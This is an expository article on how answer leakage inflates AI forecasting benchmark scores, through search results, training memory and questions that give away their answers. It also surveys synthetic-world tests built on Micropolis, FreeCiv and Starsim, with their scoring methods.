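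El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page had revealed the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They had selected questions with severe leaks, so leaks would improve scores less in a typical test. Clean pages barely improved the score on these questions, so an evaluator who trusted the date filter would have mistaken the effect of leaked answers for skill at using news.

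The problem grows with time, as websites update their pages. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. But answers can leak within a few weeks. In September 2026, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions. After the markets had settled, the researchers repeated the searches for 60 questions, asking only for pages from before the forecast. The results from one service, Exa, practically gave away the outcome of 92% of these questions. Exa removed pages with dates that were too recent but kept undated ones, which made up 61% of its results.

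Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the pages that another service, Tavily, had returned while the questions were open. It scored 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results from after the event and 0.080 with Exa's. The last two scores are better than the market's and better than any model in the study achieved on live evidence.

A search can leak the answer even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for results from before 2020. Among the top results was an article on how the Electoral College works, a subject that became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the Covid-19 pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Screening the pages for later facts cannot remove this kind of leak. Testers can rank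 pages by simple word counts or with an older model, but the search may then find worse evidence.

### Questions that give away their own answers

In 2021, it was an open question whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model asked the same question in a 2025 test can deduce the answer without forecasting. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could know the answer in 2025 only if she had already died. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. A model can exploit it without remembering her death or searching for it, as long as it realizes when the test is taking place.

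Some datasets that researchers have used to test forecasting include questions whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they have already resolved. One dataset, published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024, consists of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset could be answered this way without any forecasting. In a second dataset, of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a forecaster that doesn't exploit this has an average score of 0.15, where 0 is perfect, then perfect answers on a tenth of the questions would lower the average to about 0.135. That improvement is larger than many of the differences between leading systems.

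Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which they could already have verified any possible answer. A related bias, which is harder to remove, arises when researchers use AI to write questions from news reports after the event, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort questions into likely yes and likely no, could get more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions right.

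Such datasets also leave questions out. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though someone in 2024 could have asked it and the answer would have been zero.

### Measuring the inflation

The usual check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why this fails. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have seen an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the forecasts of human crowds. The likelier explanation is that a model whose training ended in December has more relevant information for forecasting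 January than June, and so forecasts January better without any leak. An auditor using the usual check would have taken the difference for leakage.

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this honest advantage from remembered answers, however many questions a tester adds. The tester needs other information, such as the model's cutoff date. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening there points to leakage. The tester can also use a second model that cannot have seen the answers and subtract its change in score from the first model's. This works only if the two models' honest knowledge fades at the same rate. When the researchers used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo for comparison, they found an apparent leak of 0.055, but with a better-matched model they found no significant leak.

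They also work out how much a half-remembered answer is worth. Suppose that memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would honestly have been to the actual outcome. The remaining error shrinks by that fraction, and the Brier score squares the error:

Brier score with the leak = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

If a model with no memory of the outcome would have forecast 40% and the event happened, its score would be 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of what perfect recall would produce. The formula also implies that leaks matter most on surprising outcomes, where the error without memory is large, provided that the model learned something about them.

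To test these ideas, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens, or word fragments, of text. The text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, but the researchers removed those outcomes from the second copy's text. One document stating the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. These results broadly support the formula, although it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

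The evidence on commercial models was mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's retrospective forecasts with forecasts that two related models had made in real time. They found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the jump was only 0.034 and was not significant. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but the method could miss effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and leaks that small could still change a ranking.

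If the method can estimate the average inflation over all the older questions, a tester can add that estimate to the measured Brier score to correct it. The jump found for GPT-5.5 can't be used this way because it applies to questions near the cutoff, and leakage may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons a model gives. Their program splits an explanation into single claims and searches for the date on which each became public. It then has the model forecast again with different combinations of the claims, to estimate how much each one moved the prediction. That estimate, known as a Shapley value, serves as the claim's weight:

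leakage rate = weight of claims from after the forecast date / weight of all claims

If three claims have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and only the first comes from after the forecast date, the leakage rate is 60%. The researchers used 2,769 questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models they tested. On those, the average leakage rates were:

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
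|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search with claim checks | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last method, TimeSPEC, has a second step that removes claims that are too recent and searches again for replacements. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed. For Qwen, search had improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146, and the checks worsened it to 0.161, removing about a third of the apparent benefit of search. On the other 827 questions, which had resolved after all the cutoffs, date-filtered search still produced leakage rates of 17% to 19%. Memory could not have contributed to this leakage, so the later information must have come from the search engine.

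These rates cover only what a model writes down. An instruction to ignore later events reduced leakage in Claude's stated reasons to 1%, but Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later information that never appears in the explanation. The model that writes TimeSPEC's final forecast can also draw on what it learned in training, whatever claims it receives. The method is therefore good for detecting leaks from a search engine, but it provides only weak evidence that a model's training isn't leaking into its forecasts.

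### Frozen archives and replayed markets

A stronger defense against search leaks is to save the web pages while the question is still open, as the Bench to the Future series does. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,000 saved pages for each question. The model can search and read freely within the saved pages but not outside them. Nobody can update these pages, and every system has the same material. The best single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131.

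Saving pages doesn't keep answers out of a model's training data. When the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, its forecasts seemed to draw on events after October 2025. The question set had become unsuitable for a leading model within about half a year. The first edition, with 299 questions, had become outdated in the same way. Testing each new generation of models requires new questions, with pages saved before the answers are known.

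*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the series' search tool ranks results with today's Google before discarding pages outside the archive, so later events can still influence which pages come first. The tool's developers acknowledge this. A team can also tune its program to a fixed set of questions until the score is a poor measure of forecasting skill, so FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test. It reports that rankings on its past questions track those on live ones, which is encouraging, though the company sells the forecaster it develops this way.

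Wang and colleagues wanted a test that they could rebuild for any recent date without planning it in advance. Their first set has 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026. Half of the search results come from an archive of about 20 million news captures, ranked using word counts from that archive alone. The other half come from the live web, after an AI reviewer has checked whether each page was public by July 1. The reviewer sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favor pages that point to the right answer. It withheld 16% of some 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of its decisions with more computing effort, they found 14 pages it had let through that seemed to disclose later events. Some leaks therefore remain, though far fewer than with a date filter alone.

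ForecastGym takes the opposite approach and records the search results, in their original order, every two days until shortly before the outcome. This removes the ranking leak as well, but models can't choose their own searches, which hurt their forecasts. All four main models did worse than the market, with Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 against 0.176. In cases where the models trailed badly, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the pages as to misreading of the pages. In Wang and colleagues' test, where agents researched freely, the best three did slightly better than the market. That comparison covers only 54 questions, so the result may be luck, but it is also consistent with restricted research holding models back.

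Hindcast tests models on 216 resolved Polymarket markets. Ye and colleagues collected about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each market, a model could read only those posted before a chosen moment, here the day before the market closed. The database checks the time stamp of every item it returns. The market price at the same moment serves as a human forecast for comparison. Access to the archive improved the scores of eight of nine open models. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better).

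That gain may overstate how much Reddit helps with an ordinary question. The researchers did not show the model the outcomes, but they used them to choose the markets. An automated search looked for posts that supported the correct outcome, and the researchers kept only markets with strong evidence. They also balanced the set between yes and no, although 83% of the resolved markets in their pool had ended in no. Where the archive held only speculation, reading it made forecasts worse.

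### Models with an early cutoff

The most direct way to keep later knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can ask the 2015 model about 2016 without telling it to forget anything. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) had already released instruction-following models, including one whose training text ends in 1999.

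Most forecasting results so far concern the stock market. The DatedGPT models predicted returns from more than 61,000 news headlines and reached a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 3.2. Few real funds sustain a ratio near that, so the result probably depends a good deal on how the simulated trades work. The comparison between models is more informative because it directly estimates how much leaked knowledge helps in this task. For each standard deviation in the forecast, models whose training covered the outcomes gained 0.26 percentage points more return than models whose training did not.

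These models are much weaker than the systems that people want to evaluate. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By July 2026, *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) had reported a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The model's language skills were close to those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, two small models trained without a date limit, and its economic forecasts produced profitable simulated portfolios. But a good score for a small dated model is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 or Claude would have forecast the same events.

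Levine, Duvenaud and Radford go back much further. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), they released a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. As an early measure of foresight, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how well it predicted the wording. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the decline leveled off. This is still far from a test in which a model gives probabilities for events and is scored against the outcomes.

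Even a strict date limit is hard to enforce. Libraries misdate documents, and old books come with modern introductions. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, because a weak model might have been trained on text about an event and still fail to recall it.

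### A retrospective match with superforecasters

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025), from a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, reported one of the results behind the early claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. In its system, ten agents each search for news and make a forecast. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements, searches again to resolve them and produces one probability. Because language models tend to stay too close to 50%, a last step moves that probability toward 0% or 100%. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant.

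The superforecasters made their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, but the AI system made its predictions afterwards. Search is the more worrying source of leaks, because the system needed it to match the superforecasters. Before the supervisor and the final adjustment, the system scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with it. Memory is probably not the main concern, since o3, the OpenAI model the team used for comparison, has a stated cutoff of May 2024.

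Alur and colleagues tested how much leaked answers affected their system's score. They had an AI judge flag suspicious search results, checked 502 of its decisions by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every flagged forecast changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.003.

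These checks make it unlikely that obvious leaks produced the result, but they don't rule out subtler ones. In the hand-checked sample, the judge caught 16 leaks and missed 9. Even a low rate of leaks per search result can affect many questions. In the 93 questions on which El Lahib and colleagues tested forecasts, an average of only 2.6 out of about 100 pages per question gave the answer away, but those pages roughly halved the Brier score. The judge looked for later facts, so it would not have flagged old pages that ranked highly because of later events. A few of the ForecastBench questions also have deadlines decades away but resolve as soon as something happens, so any that have already resolved must have resolved yes.

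Without the final adjustment, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. To make the comparison fair, the team applied the same adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that gave them the best score, and the AI system still scored better. The system had also seen market prices for some questions, which is a separate problem from leakage.

On a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, though combining the two gave a better score than either alone. The team also ran a small live test in August 2025, in which no answers could leak. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but with so few questions the difference could be luck. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time. The live test shows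 that the system could use current news well, but no superforecasters took part.

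## How a synthetic world becomes a forecasting test

A synthetic world can avoid both the wait for events in live tests and the leaked answers in retrodiction, because its future does not exist until a program computes it. IARPA proposed a test of this kind in 2017, before language models were used as forecasters, for a research program called FOCUS. Forecasters would read reports on games of Civilization between computer players, and their forecasts of alternative histories would be scored by rerunning the simulation. Lee and colleagues use much the same design in ForecastBench-Sim, with language models as the forecasters.

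### From snapshot to score

The November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim needs simulators whose random events all follow from a seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. Two runs from the same state with the same seed are identical, and a new seed gives a different future under the same rules. The city simulator, Micropolis, originally took a new seed from the computer's clock whenever it loaded a city, so the researchers had to change its code.

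The simulator runs a world up to a chosen moment, and the researchers save its complete state as a snapshot. A program then turns part of that state into a written report, which is all a forecaster learns about this particular world. For FreeCiv, the report is about 300 lines long. It gives each civilization's score, government, treasury, technologies, cities and military strength at turn 60 and at every fifth turn before that. It also includes the relations between every pair of civilizations and a dated log of events, such as the founding or capture of a city.

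Next, the program writes questions by filling in templates. One template produces questions about whether a civilization will discover a technology by a given turn, such as whether the Latvians in one game will discover University by turn 90. With 23 templates for yes/no questions, the program produced 23,241 candidate questions from eight games.

To find the answers, the researchers play the world forward from the snapshot 1,000 times, using a new seed for each replay. If the Latvians discovered University by turn 90 in 640 of the replays, the event's probability, q, would be 64%. A forecast's score depends on its distance from q, so a model that answered 60% would do well regardless of whether the Latvians discovered University in any particular game.

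The researchers also use the replays to choose questions. They put events with a probability q above zero but no higher than 5% in a separate set of tail questions. From the candidates between 5% and 95%, the FreeCiv test takes equal numbers from five equal bands of probability. Most of these candidates lie near the ends of the range, so the selection has a larger share of questions near 50% than the game naturally produces, which improves the score of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

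For comparison, the researchers compute simple forecasts without a model. For a yes/no question, they use the base rate, which is the average probability of "yes" on the same question in the simulator's other worlds. For a numerical question, they add the changes seen in other worlds to the current value.

All 24 models in the study answered from the report alone, at the lowest reasoning setting each offered. In Micropolis and FreeCiv, they usually answered dozens of questions in a single reply. The results therefore describe quick forecasts, not the best these models could do with more time or tools.

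### A city, five civilizations and an epidemic

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv | Starsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | A city with no mayor | Five rival civilizations | A region of 5,000 people with an infectious disease |
| Number of worlds | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Snapshot | Game years 20 and 30 | Turn 60 | Day 20 |
| Time of the answer | 3, 5, 7 or 10 years later | Turn 90, 120, 150, 180 or 210 | Day 40 or 60 |
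| Questions for each model | 3,000 yes/no, 600 numerical | 1,100 yes/no, 300 numerical, 400 repeated after a piece of news | 8 numerical, 24 more with a vaccination campaign |

Micropolis is the open-source release of SimCity, the 1989 game in which a player builds and runs a city. In this test, the program loads one of the game's built-in cities and lets it grow or decay without a player. Fires, floods, plane crashes and occasional monster attacks interrupt its development. The game is a good source of rare events because some disasters strike at a fixed rate, some become more likely as the city changes, and others can happen only once a quantity passes a threshold.

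At year 20, a city called Bruce has 23,520 people, 74 tiles of rubble and one nuclear plant. The questions for models include whether the plant will melt down and whether average pollution, now 65, will be above 60 at a later date. The same 25 yes/no questions apply to every city at every date, so their true probabilities vary widely. Of the 3,000 resulting questions, 826 concern events that happened in none of the 1,000 replays, and 940 are tail questions.

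FreeCiv adds rivals that react to one another, and the researchers use it to test how models respond to new information. After a first forecast, the model learns one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilization lost three cities, and answers the same question again. The correct answer is then the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only the replays where the fact was true. The researchers use a fact only if it held in at least 100 of the 1,000 replays. Some facts bear directly on the question and others are irrelevant, so a good forecaster must also recognize which facts to ignore.

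Starsim simulates how a disease spreads from person to person. Each person has about six contacts a day. Those who catch the disease stay infectious for ten days on average and then become immune. The four worlds differ only in how easily the disease passes between people. In the mildest outbreak, 431 people have caught it by day 20, and the model must predict how many more will catch it by day 40.

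Starsim can also produce interventional questions, which are about what would happen if someone deliberately changed the world. For these, the prompt also includes a vaccination campaign that will reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21. The simulator runs 1,000 replays for each level, which makes it possible to compare outcomes that could not all be observed in a real epidemic. In the mildest outbreak, the median number of new infections by day 40 is 1,669 without vaccination, 863 at 25% coverage, 388 at 50% and 55 at 90%.

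The researchers initially used the wrong replays to score forecasts for this simulator. They ran each outbreak 300 times from the beginning and showed models the run nearest the median. For the answers, they used the runs whose infection count on day 20 was within 15% of that run's count. But these runs differed in who had been infected and how many people were still infectious, so they represented similar outbreaks rather than the one shown to the models. The researchers later saved the exact state of the displayed outbreak, continued it 1,000 times, and rescored the numerical forecasts they had already collected.

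### One future or a thousand

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues released the first version of ForecastBench-Sim, which used only FreeCiv. They continued each game only once and used that hidden continuation to settle every question about it. The benchmark had 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 worlds, reaching as far as turn 270. The researchers also edited copies of some saved games, for example by adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, to test forecasts of what would follow. They continued each edited copy only once too, but their paper suggested replays as a possible extension.

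Replays make it possible to separate a forecaster's error from the randomness of the event. Suppose that an event's true probability is 0.7 and a model forecasts 0.6. The model's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Across many replays, the average is:

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22

A forecaster who knew the true probability and said 0.7 would still average 0.21, the lowest average any forecast can achieve. The model's excess score is 0.22 − 0.21 = 0.01, which equals the squared difference between its forecast of 0.6 and the true probability of 0.7.

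The same holds for any forecast f and true probability q. The expected Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which can be rearranged as (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the floor, so subtracting it leaves:

excess Brier score = (f − q)²

A forecast of 0.8 would have the same excess as 0.6, because both are 0.1 away from the true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 1.0 would have an excess of 0.09, although it would get a perfect score 70% of the time in a test with only one future.

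The square root of an average excess score gives a typical miss in percentage points. On FreeCiv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the best model had an average excess of 0.103, a typical miss of about 32 points. On Micropolis questions in the same range, the lowest average excess was 0.043, or about 21 points. This comparison doesn't depend on chance outcomes in one city or one war, but it is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of probabilities.

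A thousand replays still only estimate q. If the replays are independent and N is their number, scoring a forecast against the observed frequency instead of the true q gives an average of:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)/N

With the numbers above and 1,000 replays, the second part is 0.21/1,000, or about 0.0002, which is small compared with an excess of 0.01. With one replay, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, the second part is 0.21, and the formula gives the ordinary expected Brier score. The June method is therefore the case of N = 1. Its average scores can still rank forecasters, but the score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecast's quality.

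For tail questions the researchers use the logarithmic score, because the Brier score is too lenient on rare events. Subtracting the floor gives the excess in bits:

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

If the true probability q is 4%, a forecast of 0.1% is a fortieth of it and a forecast of 8% is double it. Their excess Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.0015 and 0.0016, but measured in bits, the penalty is 0.158 for the first forecast and 0.019 for the second. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%.

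On numerical questions, a model gives five percentiles. Its 90th percentile for infections, for example, is the number it thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The penalty for each infection by which this forecast misses is 0.9 points if the forecast is below the outcome and 0.1 points if it is above. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true 90th percentile. Combining the penalties for all five percentiles approximates CRPS. The researchers average this score over the replays and subtract the score that the replays' own percentiles would get. They then divide by a fixed scale so that they can combine results for quantities as different as populations and pollution levels.

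### Hidden traits and edited worlds

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) uses a modified version of the same game to test whether models understand a world as well as predict it, since a forecaster could extend a trend correctly without knowing what drives it. The models answer questions about 475 worlds, each stopped at four points. In 225 of the worlds, the rules and the skill of the computer players stay the same. The other 250 vary both, along with the size of the map and the number of civilizations (three to ten).

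At each moment a model receives three reports, usually 40 turns apart, and a summary of the events in between. For forecasts it also receives each civilization's current aims, such as whether it is preparing for war. One version of the test covers the whole world, while another shows only what a single civilization could see. Some questions call for ordinary forecasts, such as the size of an army or the probability that a civilization will capture a city. Nearly all the yes/no forecasting questions include the base rate, and a model gets credit only for improving on it.

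Other questions are about facts that are already settled but hidden. FreeCiv gives each computer player numerical traits that influence its decisions. The model must rank the civilizations by how inclined they are to aggression, expansion, trade and building. It must also judge how often disasters strike and how many resources city growth and research require in this world, choosing from three levels for each. The game stores the answers, so the tester doesn't have to run the world forward. For these questions the researchers leave out the civilizations' current aims, because these could reveal the answers.

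In the standard game, several of the traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended. The researchers changed the code in five places so that the traits would influence behavior and enemies could make peace. Even then, the traits left only faint evidence. The researchers trained a simple statistical program on detailed records of each civilization's previous 80 turns, which held more information than the models received. When the program compared two civilizations on a trait, it ranked them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers therefore can't tell much about a model's reasoning from a low score on these questions unless they also know how much evidence was available.

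A third group of questions concerns interventions. The researchers edit a saved game and ask the model to forecast again. They run four continuations from each suitable save:

- an unedited control, which supplies the outcome without the intervention;
- a repeat of the control, which checks that reloading the game gives the same result;
- a real edit, such as destroying large cities or sharply raising a civilization's aggression;
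- a placebo, a similar edit that should matter little, such as destroying small cities or raising aggression slightly.

The placebo shows whether a model responds to the substance of a change or just to being told that something has changed. If the model moves its forecast as much for a tiny increase in aggression as for a huge one, it is overreacting to the wording.

The researchers use a score called capture to measure how well the model predicts the size of an edit's effect. They take the difference between the model's forecasts for the edited world and the control, then compare it with the actual difference between the two games. Suppose an edit shrinks an army by 10 units and the model predicts a fall of 25. The error is 15, or 1.5 times the real effect, so capture is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of no effect scores 0.

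The "real effect" in this calculation is partly luck. An edit may cause an extra battle, which uses up random numbers that the unedited game would have used for something else, and from then on the two games draw different luck. Even placebo edits, which should hardly matter, changed the measured quantity in 44% of comparisons with their controls. Starsim's questions about vaccination largely avoid the problem because 1,000 replays at each vaccination level average out the luck. Li and colleagues compare only one edited future with one control, but this lets them cover 475 different worlds, compared with 27 in ForecastBench-Sim.

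Without a true probability for every question, CivWorldBench needs another way to show how good a score is. It places each score between two reference lines:

completion = (model's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For numerical forecasts, the floor is the accuracy of extending the recent trend in a straight line. The ceiling is the accuracy of a forecaster who knows the game's rules and the complete saved state, but not the future dice rolls. The researchers reran the game from 92 saved states, with nine futures for each, and estimated that such a forecaster would remove 68% of the trend's error. The model Kimi K3 removed 34% in the whole-world version on the 225 standard worlds, halfway from the floor to the ceiling.

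Another line, labeled "expert," shows the results of a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, given a manual on the game, lessons from 447 other worlds, and tools for calculation. It read the same reports as the unaided models. Across all the tasks, it achieved 51% completion, compared with 28% for the same model without help and 29% for the best unaided model, Claude Opus 5. The reports therefore contained a good deal of information that the unaided models failed to use. Since the expert received the manual and the tools together, the comparison does not show which helped more.

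The percentages are harder to interpret than the raw score, because the floor is not always a sensible forecast. For capture, the researchers set the floor at −1, the score a model gets when its errors are twice as large as the effects. The ceiling is 0.39 on the standard worlds, so a model that never predicted any effect would score 0, which converts to 72% completion.

### What the report leaves out

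A model can do badly in a synthetic world because it misreads the report, because the report omits something important, or because it reasons poorly. The June version of ForecastBench-Sim included 727 questions to detect misreading. They asked for facts about the snapshot that were in the report, such as how many cities a civilization has at turn 60. In one sample report, the Komi have 19 cities. A model that cannot find that number is unlikely to forecast reliably whether they will have more than 25 by turn 240.

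The nine models that the June paper examined most closely easily passed the yes/no reading checks. Their Brier scores on the checks were all below 0.032, compared with 0.220 to 0.313 on questions about the future, so most of their mistakes must have come from something other than failing to find a number. But copying a figure from a table is much easier than combining dozens of figures, so the checks could have missed subtler failures of comprehension.

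In a pilot described in the same paper, ten people read two of the reports and answered 24 numerical questions. The average of their forecasts scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading probability evenly over the available ranges. The researchers concluded only that people could take the test. Neither this pilot nor CivWorldBench's "expert" gives synthetic worlds a standard comparable to the superforecasters in the live tests.

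Omissions are harder to deal with, because the replays start from the full saved state, while the forecaster sees only the report. In the November version, the FreeCiv report omits the map and the technology each civilization is working toward, and the replays depend on both. A forecaster with access to the whole saved game could therefore achieve an excess score of zero, but one who sees only the report may be unable to.

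Imagine that a report fits two saved games equally well. In one, an enemy army stands beside a city and the chance of capture is 90%. In the other the army is far away and the chance is 50%. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart should say 70%. The forecast misses by 20 points in either case, so its excess Brier score is 0.04, although the forecaster has made no mistake. In general, if q̄ is the average of q over all the saved games that fit the report, then:

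expected excess = (f − q̄)² + variance of q among those games

The forecaster can reduce the first part to zero by reasoning well. The second part is the information gap, and only a fuller report can shrink it. The gap is the same for everyone who reads the same report, so it should not change the ranking of forecasters over many worlds. With only eight FreeCiv games, a model could still gain or lose by luck when it guesses what the reports left out. Extra replays would not reduce this luck, because every replay of a game starts from the same hidden facts.

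Starsim offers a way to see how much the gap matters, because its report contains nearly everything needed for a good forecast. The standard equations for an epidemic of this kind follow the number of people who can still catch the disease, S, and the number who are infectious, I, in a population of N:

new infections per day = 6 × p × S × I / N

Here 6 is the number of daily contacts and p is the chance that a contact passes on the disease. In the mildest outbreak p is 0.03, and on day 20 the report lists 431 people ever infected and 327 still infectious. That leaves 4,569 who can still catch it, so the formula gives about 54 new infections a day at first, while about 33 people recover each day. Repeating the calculation day by day gives a forecast for day 40 or 60.

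The researchers made such forecasts for all four outbreaks without vaccination, and each came within 12% of the true median. Only 7 of the 24 models scored better, even though the method loses points for giving a single number with no allowance for uncertainty. The calculation uses figures printed in the report, so missing information can't explain why the other 17 models did worse.

In FreeCiv, the evidence is less direct. On questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the base rate from other games had an average excess of 0.074, better than every model. The base rate uses very little information about the game being forecast, so hidden details such as the position of an army were probably not the models' main handicap. But it draws on thousands of replays of other games, which the models never saw. The models may not have known how FreeCiv games usually develop, and the report did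 not include this information.

CivWorldBench tested the same forecaster with different amounts of information. When the "expert" read reports on the whole world, its error on numerical forecasts was 37% lower than the trend's. When it could see only what one civilization saw, its error was 29% lower. The ceiling stayed at 68% because it is always based on the complete saved state, so the lower completion score partly reflects a less informative report.

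Lee and colleagues propose two remedies for ForecastBench-Sim. A tester could give models the full saved state, perhaps with tools to search it, or could vary the contents of the report and measure how much each omission worsens the forecasts.

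## What a model may already know about a synthetic world

The claim that a synthetic world cannot leak its answers is based on the premise that a model can recall an outcome only if that outcome was in its training data. If a tester creates a world after the model's training has ended and keeps it private, the world's later states were not in any training data, so the model can't recall them. Lee and colleagues point out that the tester then doesn't need to trust the developer's reported cutoff date.

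The argument holds for outcomes as long as the world is new and stays private. ForecastBench-Sim doesn't fully meet these conditions. Its cities come with Micropolis, so their starting maps are public, although what happens afterwards depends on the seed. Lee and colleagues have also published their questions with the true probabilities. Future models may be trained on these, so testing them fairly will require new worlds.

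The argument doesn't cover the simulator's rules. What happens next in a simulated world depends on those rules as well as its current state, and the rules are rarely new. Micropolis's source code has been public since 2008, FreeCiv is open source, and the equations for an epidemic are in textbooks. Lee and colleagues think all their simulators are probably in models' training data, and warn that new seeds cannot guarantee an uncontaminated test.

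### Expertise or contamination?

Imagine two models that reason equally well, except that model A has read the source code of a city simulator and model B has not. In the code, a certain disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of striking on each turn. The question is whether it will strike in the next 144 turns. Model A calculates:

1 − (499/500)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 25%

Model B has only the report on the city, which lists four such disasters in the 960 turns so far. That is one every 240 turns, and the same calculation gives 45%. The true probability is 25%, so A's excess Brier score is 0 and B's is 0.04. B's method was sensible, but by chance the city had suffered about twice as many disasters as the code would produce on average.

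One can defend Model A's advantage as ordinary expertise. A meteorologist can fairly use physics to forecast the weather, and a model that has read a lot of military history should do better on questions about a war. Model A had not seen what happens to this city, so it had to recognize which rule applied and work out what followed from it. Its answer of 25% still leaves the outcome uncertain.

The argument for calling A's knowledge of the game contamination is that its lead over B depends on what its developer happened to put in the training data. Military history may help with the next war, but knowing the disaster rate in an old computer game helps only with that game. In a simulator with different rules, A and B would do equally well. A leaderboard that put A above B would therefore reflect their training data, but users might think it measured their judgment.

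The disagreement is mostly about what the score should measure. If the goal is to forecast Micropolis cities, A is the better forecaster. But Lee and colleagues describe predicting complex systems as one of the most general tests of reasoning under uncertainty, and for that purpose A's lead is misleading, even though no answer has leaked.

### What models know about Micropolis

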